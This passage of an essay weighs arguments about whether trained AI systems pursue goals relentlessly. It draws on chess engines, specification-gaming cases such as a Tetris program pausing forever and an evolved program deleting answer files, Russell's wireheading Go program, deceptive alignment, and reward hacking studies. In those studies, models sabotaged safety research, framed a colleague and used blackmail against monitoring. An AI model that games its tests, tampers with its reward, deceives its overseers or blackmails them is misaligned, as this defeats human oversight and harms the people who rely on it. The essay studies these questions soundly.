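It is also unclear why creating new ideas should require the freedom to change every goal. A mathematician can abandon many approaches and invent a new branch of mathematics without ever doubting that she wants the proof. Language models have produced new mathematical results when people asked for them. Deutsch could answer that these results aren't the kind of creativity he means, but then he would have to say what useful work an obedient system won't be able to do.

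### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore made a different argument against Omohundro in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He attacks stories in which a superintelligence carries out a harmless instruction with terrible results. In the title example, an AI nanny told to make people happy decides to put them all on a dopamine drip.

Loosemore thinks these stories contradict themselves. The machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong when its programmers tell it that the drip is obviously a mistake. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. He argues that Omohundro's robot could be so single-minded only if it ignored these limits.

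Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's answer to an earlier critic. Yudkowsky thought that people who make this objection imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the AI's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes, when there is only the code. Programmers could add code that checks what they meant, but that code could be wrong too. An AI programmed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains.

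Loosemore asks why an AI that was supposed to check with its programmers first would rewire their brains without asking. The answer depends on how the programmers wrote the check. If they told the AI to maximise their satisfaction, rewiring would be one way to increase it. If they instead required the AI to get their permission before every action, it couldn't start the rewiring until they agreed. Loosemore is therefore right that a check need not fail in the way Yudkowsky described, though nothing guarantees that the programmers will write the safe version, as Yudkowsky says.

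The charge of contradiction is weaker. A system can doubt its beliefs without doubting its objective. Stockfish reversed its evaluation of Plaskett's Puzzle when it searched more deeply, but no amount of searching would have made it prefer to lose. The nanny could likewise agree that its programmers never intended the drip and that it had made a mistake by their standard. This would give it a reason to stop only if its objective included doing what they intended.

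Loosemore's better argument is that the stories assume a logical machine with a separate list of goals, and nobody has made a generally intelligent machine of that kind. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which a huge number of small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Motivation would come from the same process, so one badly worded goal couldn't override everything else. He wrote that people are already intelligences of this kind.

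Language models are closer to a mind with many weak constraints than to one with a fixed goal, since nobody writes a list of goals into them. This counts against treating Omohundro's robot as a guide to every future AI. But we can't infer what the constraints favour just from knowing that they are many and weak. They could leave people out, like the millions of strange aims in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

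He ends by predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. This prediction assumes that the AI would want to be corrected, which is what he needed to show.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made the objection more carefully in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the standard case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, which they think requires general intelligence like ours, including the ability to reflect on one's goals. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. If the premises use "intelligence" in different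 senses, they do not together support the case for catastrophe.

The second premise is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In the same 2012 paper that Thorstad criticises, Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom says that by intelligence he means something like skill at instrumental reasoning.

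Chess engines show how a planner's ability can be separate from its goal. If someone reversed the sign of Stockfish's evaluation for both sides, the same search would look for ways to get itself checkmated. It would need new settings to do this well, because its shortcuts assume normal chess, but it wouldn't need to be any less intelligent. The separation is less obvious in a learned policy, where skill and aims may depend on each other. A language model learns what people know and what they care about from the same texts, so changing its aims may require more than changing one number.

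Bostrom's defenders can reply to Müller and Cannon that a machine much better than people at finding means to an end, in science, business and war as well as in games, would be very hard to control even if it never evaluated whether its goal was worthwhile. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that it could become superintelligent in the sense the first premise requires.

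An AI that reflects on its goal might not change it. One of Soares's readers imagined a highly paid job in child trafficking that comes with a pill to remove your moral objections. You would refuse the job even though you could foresee being happy after taking the pill, because you would judge the offer by your current values. An AI might protect its goal for the same reason.

But people don't protect all their goals like this. Another reader compared many of her own wants to an apple pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone trying to keep it going forever. She wondered whether future AI systems would have fixed goals or goals that come and go like this. She added that a system could still resist interference with such a goal while it lasted, just as the owners would try to keep the business open through a bad week.

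The best reason to doubt that a general AI would have one permanent objective is that any agent that can do long tasks must be able to drop plans that have stopped being useful. Whether it could also drop its deepest aims, or has any real aims at all, depends on how its developers build and train it. The orthogonality thesis can't settle this because it is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It refutes the claim that a very intelligent machine must have decent goals, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

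### Failing long before it matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument on how people adopt technology rather than on the nature of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off at once and have it redesigned.

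Organisations don't give important decisions to a system until it has done well at less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a system without common sense about its instructions would fail these early tests, long before anyone trusted it with enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is a strong reply to the story of Loosemore's nanny, and it doesn't require the machine to question its own goal, because organisations would reject a robot that steals paperclips as a bad product.

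The usual reply is that the tests remove systems that misunderstand people, but a system that understands people perfectly and has other aims is more worrying. Such a system could behave well while it had little power, because it expected its overseers to stop it otherwise. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for before and after release, and they point out that tests for it are already a standard part of safety evaluations.

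However, a dangerous system can pass its trial tasks without being deceptive. If it does something disastrous in one of every 10,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 trial tasks without a disaster (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). If its owners then use it for a million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters. Small jobs may also never present the situations that matter most. For example, watching a robot buy paperclips can't show us whether it would accept being replaced if it were running the company.

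Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that organisations should add responsibility in small steps and keep testing as they go. Their argument would then depend on how patient organisations are, and would weaken if competition led them to skip steps or explain away a failure.

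## Whether only the small set of moves keeps an engine harmless

Unlike a robot that goes out to buy paperclips, Stockfish can't steal anything. MIRI's employee thinks Stockfish is safe because it can do so little, while the Utrecht project's explanation is that its goal has no meaning beyond the board. One way to compare these explanations is to add one action to those the planner can take, without changing the planner itself.

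### One extra action

Suppose an engine is choosing between a rook move, with a predicted 0.55 chance of winning, and a bishop move, with a predicted 0.48 chance. Its programmers then add a third action, "edit the stored board", which removes the opponent's queen from the computer's record of the game. The edit would actually give the engine a 0.97 chance of winning, but whether the engine chooses it depends on how the programmers built the rest of the system.

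| How the system works | Value it gives the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is missing from the action set | None | Plays the rook move |
| The edit is available, but the world model predicts that it has no effect | 0.50 | Plays the rook move |
| The edit is available, and the world model predicts its effect correctly | 0.97 | Edits the board |
| The world model predicts the effect correctly, but the objective counts only wins by legal moves | 0 | Plays the rook move |
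| A policy copies the planner's past legal moves without comparing results | None | Plays the rook move |

The value of 0.50 assumes that the program expects the edit to waste its turn and leave an even game.

Only the planner that correctly predicts the edit's result, and has an objective that doesn't exclude the edit, will choose it. This planner has the same objective and search as an ordinary engine, and it picks 0.97 over 0.55 for the same reason it picked 0.55 over 0.48. That supports the MIRI employee's argument, because the engine needed no new objective to start cheating. It also agrees with the Utrecht project's concession that a chess program might use actions outside the game if it had them.

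The critics are right that the extra action isn't enough to make an engine harmful, because an engine that can't predict the edit's effect will ignore it. Byrnes's distinction between planning and imitation also matters, because the policy that copies the planner's games never compares the edit with other actions. But that policy's safety depends on the games it copies, and it would have learned to make edits if the planner's past games had included them.

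Changing the objective works only if the program can tell a legal win from an illegal one. As with the lies in Byrnes's argument, a weak check isn't enough. An engine that gets nothing for a caught edit will still edit the board if the check catches fewer than about 43% of edits (0.97 × 0.57 ≈ 0.55). A reliable check is easy to write for chess, because a program can replay the moves and compare the result with the stored board, but few other activities have such complete rules.

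### Programs that found an unexpected means

Some real game programs have had unexpected means available to them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 competition among students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was a version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in which players had to get five in a row on an unlimited board. Most of the students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly copies the most successful networks with small random changes.

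This network took in the board and output the coordinates of a move, which could be extremely large numbers, without doing any search. Networks evolved that won many games by first playing a very distant square. Their opponents expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A square a million places away both horizontally and vertically would require a grid of 10¹² squares, or a terabyte of memory at one byte per square.

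The network had no world model and didn't predict the crash. Evolution kept whatever won. The table describes how a system whose parts are already fixed chooses an action, but selecting systems by their results can also produce one that uses a means it can't represent. Counting only wins by legal moves wouldn't have helped, because playing on the distant square was legal on an unlimited board.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a case outside games that is closer to editing the stored board. Researchers were evolving computer programs and scoring them by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program then received a perfect score.

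*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that did plan. It played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Murphy first recorded himself briefly playing a game. The program then looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as he played, such as the score or the character's position, and treated increases in them as progress. It compared some numbers in order of importance, so moving from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counted as progress even though the level number had fallen.

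The program then searched for button presses that served this objective. It ran the game in an emulator, software that reproduces the console's behaviour exactly, so it could save the game, try some button presses, check the memory and go back. It kept 40 possible futures of up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) and committed to ten frames at a time.

The program was terrible at Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together to clear lines. It piled up blocks haphazardly, probably because placing each one earns a few points immediately, and it never cleared a line. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The start button, which pauses the game, was among its options because Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus.

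The program sometimes paused only temporarily. In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger. It resumed once it had found a promising sequence of button presses among the random ones it was trying, and then killed three monsters. Murphy thinks the program probably still counted a paused game as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

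The emulator predicted the effect of pausing perfectly, and nothing in the learned objective ruled out pausing. So Murphy's program resembles the engine that edits the board, although pausing is an ordinary part of the game. It also had a small action set, since the controller's eight buttons allow only 256 combinations in each frame. The program was harmless because everything it did happened inside an emulated console, not because it had few actions or used only the means Murphy expected.

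The Tetris program came up in a LessWrong discussion of whether chess programs want to win. One participant imagined a model that knew a great deal about the world, could write anything, and was trained under extreme pressure never to lose at chess. The participant expected the model to find strategies outside the game, but later admitted that it might refuse to play. Someone else agreed that refusing was the easiest way never to lose, and gave Murphy's program as an example.

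An AI with more options may use them to do less, depending on its objective. An AI whose objective is never to lose could achieve it by refusing to play. Refusing would not help Omohundro's robot, whose objective is to win as many games as possible.

### Whether AlphaZero could crowd out other programs

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever trying to kill other programs on the same computer to free up resources. The commenter thought a theory of goal-directed AI that couldn't explain this wasn't very useful. Someone replied that an evolved program might learn to do it, but one that used search never would. Another participant then described how even AlphaZero might do so.

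AlphaZero has to store the positions it has examined, so a larger search needs more memory. If its programmers forgot to limit its memory use, or set the limit wrongly, the search could use up all the computer's memory. The operating system would then kill a program to free some. It might choose an unrelated program and leave AlphaZero running, a kind of mistake the participant had seen on Linux. AlphaZero could then use the freed memory to examine more positions and play better.

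Training might then favour whatever style of play led to this. AlphaZero could learn to aim early in the game for positions that made its search spread out and exhaust the memory, and then benefit from the extra memory. It wouldn't need to know that other programs existed.

The participant admitted that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit, depending on how the program extends its search and carries values back up the tree. They thought a network would be more likely to detect it in related designs where the network controls the search directly.

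The first commenter replied that the whole story depends on details of the program and the operating system. Someone applying a general theorem about goal-directed agents to AlphaZero probably wouldn't think about memory limits, and anyone who did could just cap the program's memory without needing the theorem.

This is a good objection to the scenario as a prediction about AlphaZero. Another is that AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so the extra memory would normally help both sides, and neither would win more often. The scenario still shows that a program can affect its computer in ways that aren't on its list of moves, and that training could in principle reward some of those effects.

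Even then, AlphaZero would have learned only one way to get more memory, and if someone capped its memory, it wouldn't look for another. Similarly, the noughts-and-crosses network couldn't have looked for another way to crash an opponent that had plenty of memory. Both would be ruthless in their use of the computer, but not tenacious. To get around the cap, AlphaZero would need a world model that included the computer.

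### Russell's Go program

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a Go program that acquires such a world model. He explains that AlphaGo's own model covers only the 361 points on the board. That model doesn't include the computer AlphaGo runs on, or the code that decides who has won and sends it a reward of +1, so AlphaGo can't represent its moves as affecting that code.

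Russell's imaginary version, AlphaGo++, has a design closer to what we might expect of human-level AI. It would infer that the world extends beyond the board, because something must be carrying out its calculations and its opponent's moves must come from somewhere. It would experiment until it understood the computer and its own code, and would conclude that other beings must exist. It would then arrange stones in patterns to see whether those beings could interpret them, develop a language, and persuade them to change its reward so that it always got +1.

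Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. Russell thinks a sufficiently capable program designed to maximise its reward signal would inevitably do it.

In Russell's story, AlphaGo++ can still only place stones on a board, but its world model now includes people who can see them. A choice among 361 points can carry up to 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 361 ≈ 8.5), so a hundred moves could carry a message of roughly a hundred characters. If the story is possible, a small set of moves is not enough to keep a program harmless once it models people who respond to those moves.

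The weak part of the story is how the program would learn all this. As zulupineapple argued about chess, training does little to make a network model anything outside the game, and Russell simply assumes a design that would investigate the outside world. AlphaGo++ would also need someone to notice the patterns, and nobody watches most of the games a program plays against itself. A language model has neither problem, because its training already includes information about people, and people read its output.

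Russell's conclusion also depends on the objective. He distinguishes the reward signal from the actual reward, which the signal only indicates. If AlphaGo++'s objective were to win rather than to receive +1, a signal stuck at +1 would be useless because it would no longer show whether the program was winning. A program built to make this distinction would have a reason to leave the signal alone, like the engine that counts only wins by legal moves.

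Go's rules define a win, but success is much harder to define outside a game. For example, no rulebook lists every legitimate way to get a swimming pool open on time. Russell expects the usual method of giving machines fixed objectives to become less and less workable in real applications, because people find it difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly.

Russell also warns that we can't prove anything about real machines by supposing that a robot has a certain purpose. He doubts that even AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, because when it calculates that every move loses, it plays more or less at random instead of trying to trick its opponent. He adds that its behaviour might be identical to that of a machine whose purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game. The example of the edited board has the same limitation, because it shows only what would follow if the engine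 had a clear objective.

### Whether anyone could search the world like a chessboard

The critics also have a more practical objection, which is that nobody can search the world as engines search chess.

Even chess is far too large to search completely. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) gives about 35⁸⁰ (roughly 10¹²³) possible sequences of moves for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ (roughly 10³⁶⁰) for Go. Russell explained on the Artificial Intelligence Podcast that successful programs examine only a tiny part of the tree of possible moves. But they can still use the rules to work out exactly what each move does and who has won.

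Games also make learning easier. In *What next for the computer Go program*, Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says that a program can play as many games as its developers like and constantly learn which moves were good. The article contrasts this with medicine, where data on a rare disease may be scarce.

Murphy's program shows how much computation search can require, even under ideal conditions. To choose the next ten frames, a sixth of a second of play, it tested 40 short sequences of button presses against 40 futures of up to 800 frames each, for a total of up to 1.28 million frames of emulation. At about half a millisecond per frame, this would take one processor nearly eleven minutes, although Murphy reduced the time by storing results and using several processors. The program could also copy the game exactly and restore it after every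 mistake, which nobody can do with the real world.

In theory, a planner could start with no knowledge of the world and consider every possible explanation of what it observes. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, described an idealised agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. At step *k* it chooses

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Each *a* is an action, each *x* is what AIXI observes afterwards, and *r* is the reward that comes with the observation. *m* is the last step AIXI considers. The final sum covers every computer program *q* that would produce the whole series of observations, past and future, in response to AIXI's actions. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The rest of the formula resembles a chess engine's search, except that AIXI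 averages over what the world might do instead of assuming the worst.

The Utrecht project doubted that a fully general search space makes sense. AIXI shows that a general planner can at least be defined precisely without listing what the world contains. Its objective is the total reward it receives. It would edit the board instead of playing chess if its experience indicated that doing so would bring more reward. Stuart Armstrong uses AIXI as a theoretical example of how a superintelligent agent could have almost any goal, but calls it impractical.

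No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* also describes a version limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most time *t* per step. This version needs time 2^*l* × *t* for each step, which is about 10³⁰¹ times *t* even when programs are limited to 1,000 bits (125 bytes). AIXI therefore shows what an unlimited planner would do, but it is no reason to think that anyone could build one.

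A real planner has to use a rough world model that it learns from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict what its search required without being given the rules, and still played chess and Go at a superhuman level. In results published in 2025, DreamerV3 learned a world model of the video game Minecraft and trained its policy on experience simulated by that model. It collected diamonds, a task that takes many steps, without human examples. The same year, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can explore, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes.

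These systems had learned to predict games and simulated scenes, so none could have predicted what a contractor's lawyers would do if a council cancelled a swimming pool project. Language models know far more about lawyers, but they can be confidently wrong, and an error early in a long plan can make the rest useless. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could secretly work out every step of a plan to take over the world, especially since people would be trying to stop it.

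The size of the world is less of an obstacle to finding shortcuts, because a planner doesn't have to search all of it, just as someone choosing between a train and a plane doesn't have to consider every movement of her fingers. The engine that can edit the stored board doesn't need to know that the edit would give it a 0.97 chance of winning. It will make the edit even if it estimates the chance at 0.56. Some language-model agents playing chess have already tried this kind of cheating. An engine with a poor world model could also wrongly predict that an edit would work, and crash the game by making it.

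## What a trained system pursues outside its training setting

A programmer can read Stockfish's objective in its code and check whether an edited board would count as a win. With a trained network, people can only infer the goal, if it has one, from its behavior, and several goals may fit its training games equally well.

### Two programs that play alike

Rohin Shah, who pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, illustrates the difficulty with noughts and crosses in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He imagines one program that reads the board and the rules and finds the best move by minimax, and another that looks up its move in a table covering every position. They play identically until someone reverses the winning rule, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then plays the new game perfectly, while the lookup program loses to any half-competent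 opponent.

Shah uses "goal" in the stricter sense of a description that still works in new situations. The description "it is trying to win" predicts the minimax program's moves under both the old rule and the new one, but the table's moves only under the old rule. A reader suggested that making the table must have involved goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed, but replied that the goal that selects a behaviour need not be inside the system that shows it.

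The minimax program adapts because it receives the rules as input. If its programmer had instead written "three in a row wins" into the scoring, the program would search just as well, but it would complete a row whenever its opponent allowed it and lose under the new rule. It would make the same moves as the table. We could tell them apart by using a larger board, for which the table has no entries. A system can therefore plan competently in a new situation while still pursuing its old aim.

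### What the score cannot distinguish

Now suppose a network learns chess by reinforcement learning, with only legal moves available. Let *U*₁ be the objective "checkmate the opponent by legal moves" and *U*₂ the objective "make the board show checkmate". In every game *h* that can occur in training, the two give the same score. If θ stands for the network's weights and *P*θ(*h*) for the probability that a network with those weights plays game *h*, the average scores are

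$$J_1(\theta)=\sum_h P_\theta(h)\,U_1(h)=\sum_h P_\theta(h)\,U_2(h)=J_2(\theta).$$

The scores under *U*₁ and *U*₂ are equal for every possible θ, so a training method that uses only the score will make exactly the same adjustments under either objective. More games of the same kind won't distinguish the objectives. They differ only when the network can do something like edit the stored board, which is worth 0 under *U*₁ and 1 under *U*₂.

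zulupineapple was right about the scores. But training still produces one particular network, and the score is not the only thing that shapes it. Leela's value network, for example, receives only the positions of the pieces over the last few moves. If someone removed the opponent's queen from the record, the network would soon receive only positions without that queen, and would rate them as winning. Although nobody chose this, Leela's learned objective is in that respect closer to *U*₂.

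Changing a few training games could determine whether the network makes the edit. If one game in fifty offered the edit and counted an edited game as a loss, training would discourage the network from always editing.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when training leaves the aim open like this. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

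The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong thing. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

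Like AlphaZero, the agent had learned both a policy and a value function. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking when the agent stood at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent had learned a policy of moving right but a value function that favored reaching the wall, so a planner that ranked outcomes by this value would have pursued a different wrong aim from the policy.

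In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Unlike Omohundro's robot, which would drop an instrumental goal that had stopped helping, this agent kept collecting keys. That fits Soares's expectation that training will produce aims merely correlated with the intended one.

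An agent that misses the coin might simply be lost. To separate a wrong aim from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Each *R* is an aim the agent might be pursuing, each *d* is a fixed rule it might be following, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. If the agent scores badly but *p*_agent is larger, it is pursuing something other than the intended aim. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The method turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It also does not test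 whether the agent plans, and the researchers state that their work does not show that it does.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected them elsewhere. So a network doesn't necessarily learn a strange objective that happens to fit the extra examples. Varying the location was less effective in a maze where the agent had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

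### Preferences that nobody trained

More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the aims agents pursue outside training follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most learned to reach one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts. Training had never rewarded any choice between objects, so the agents could have wandered or chosen inconsistently.

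Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score *s*, so that

$$P(A\text{ rather than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The scores were 89.73% accurate at predicting which object an agent would reach more often in pairs left out of the calculation. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, they still valued features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more strongly and learned less about any new feature.

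These results are evidence against the view that a system's aims outside its training setting will have no simple description. They also bear on Byrnes's worry that reinforcement learning will wear away the decency language models learn by imitation, because early training had a lasting effect on these agents. But the agents were small networks, each training stage was equally long, and the tests changed only the objects, while the agents still moved in four directions through the same kind of maze. Nothing they did suggests that they had aims beyond the maze.

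### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers have also looked inside game-playing networks for the planning that *The Road to Wanting* expects training to produce. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without its search. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, then asked whether Leela's network used information about the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

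To find out, they replaced the network's internal data for one square with data from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the later move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Doing it to the most influential unrelated square would have reduced that probability only to about 37%. They also trained a simple program to read the later move's destination from the network's internal data. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

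The network therefore looks ahead in at least some difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different continuations, as a planner does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it considers several and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

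A network trained to play Sokoban provides stronger evidence of planning. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one bad push can make the level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that learned to play without any built-in search. The network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the method. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and marks obstacles with negative values.

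At the start of a level, the Sokoban network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it moved a box. The 2024 study showed that training had encouraged this. It is a small case of the resource-seeking Omohundro predicted, since the network used spare moves to get more computation for solving the puzzle, though the game already allowed those moves.

These studies found no evidence that the planning serves an aim outside the game. Everything they found inside the networks concerned squares, pieces, boxes and paths. The researchers were looking for plans within the game, so they might have missed something else, but the result is what zulupineapple's argument about wasted capacity predicts.

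A network also does not always act on its plan. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy network reached the winning move partway through its calculation and then gave a different answer, even though its look-ahead was working normally. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

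Leela's value output was higher for the position after the winning move in 97% of these puzzles, so a program that compared the two moves by value would usually have chosen correctly. This suggests that much of a complete engine's relentlessness comes from the search its programmers wrote around the network, which repeatedly checks the moves the policy favors against the objective. The policy alone had learned to win most of the time, and also to avoid moves that usually lose.

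### Games and language models

The effects of narrow training might spread further in language models. Training on games improves their other skills. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that a model trained on the video game Snake and a rotation puzzle became better at mathematical reasoning. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on three text games improved a small model's performance on competition mathematics. However, according to the paper, rewarding a model only for winning may teach it tricks that work only in that game.

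Neither study shows whether the models came to care about winning. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer, because it used games where some players have a secret role and must deceive the others. After reinforcement learning, the model's win rate in the secret role rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against one opponent but stayed at 37.5% against another. The model seems to have learned to fool a particular opponent. Longer training raised its win rate in the training games from 81.1% to 85.6%, while its rate in games it hadn't trained on fell from 54.4% to 44.7%.

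A model could pursue winning and still play an unfamiliar game badly, so this result is mainly evidence about skill. But if practice at winning made a model better at winning in general, we would expect the opposite result.

### When learning to cheat spreads

Most of the evidence that narrow training changes a language model's wider behaviour comes from studies of reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

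The 2025 study *School of Reward Hacks* trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant games its instructions. Many of the conversations had nothing to do with computers, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The models then cheated at new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some also began to misbehave in other ways. This shows that cheating can spread to new tasks, but because the models learned it by copying examples, it doesn't show that pursuing a score produces cheating.

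In a study reported in November 2025, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from its own production training. The researchers told the model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to its training data. Once the model had learned to cheat on the coding tasks, it also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

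Nobody outside Anthropic could check the result on the same model and tasks. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most models learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, but the effects on their other behaviour were inconsistent. In one test, a version of a small model acting as a trading assistant framed a human colleague for breaking the rules, to expand its own role, 65% of the time. The same version gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Its control model, trained in the same way on tasks where the hacks didn't work, had also become somewhat misaligned, so it is less certain how much of the misalignment came from learning to cheat. The largest model's other behaviour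 changed very little when it learned to cheat from prompts that described the hacks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, described ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. As a control, they used the same environment with the loopholes closed. They measured misbehaviour in 101 simulated conversations, in the test with the framed colleague, and in another test where the model could use blackmail to stop people from monitoring it. Across five training runs, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Models that had not learned to cheat showed no comparable increase during training.

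Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result in 2026. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes, and let the models find the loopholes themselves. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and they also cheated more often on tasks they had never seen, including a game against Stockfish. But their scores stayed close to zero on six tests taken from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. A search for other differences in GPT-OSS found nothing significant.

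### Relentless pursuit or an acquired character

Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether reinforcement learning had taught these models to pursue high scores relentlessly. If it had, it should have led them to look for a way to cheat wherever there was a score, and to try again when one method failed. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first trick they found and then stopped, even when a little more exploration would have revealed an easy way to cheat. The researchers concluded that the models had acquired a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, which made them more ruthless about the score but not very persistent.

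The training may have been too weak or too narrow to produce anything stronger. It also included a small penalty for long answers, which could have discouraged exploration. A model with more training might still develop a general drive for reward, but the result shows that a model can cheat at many tasks without developing one.

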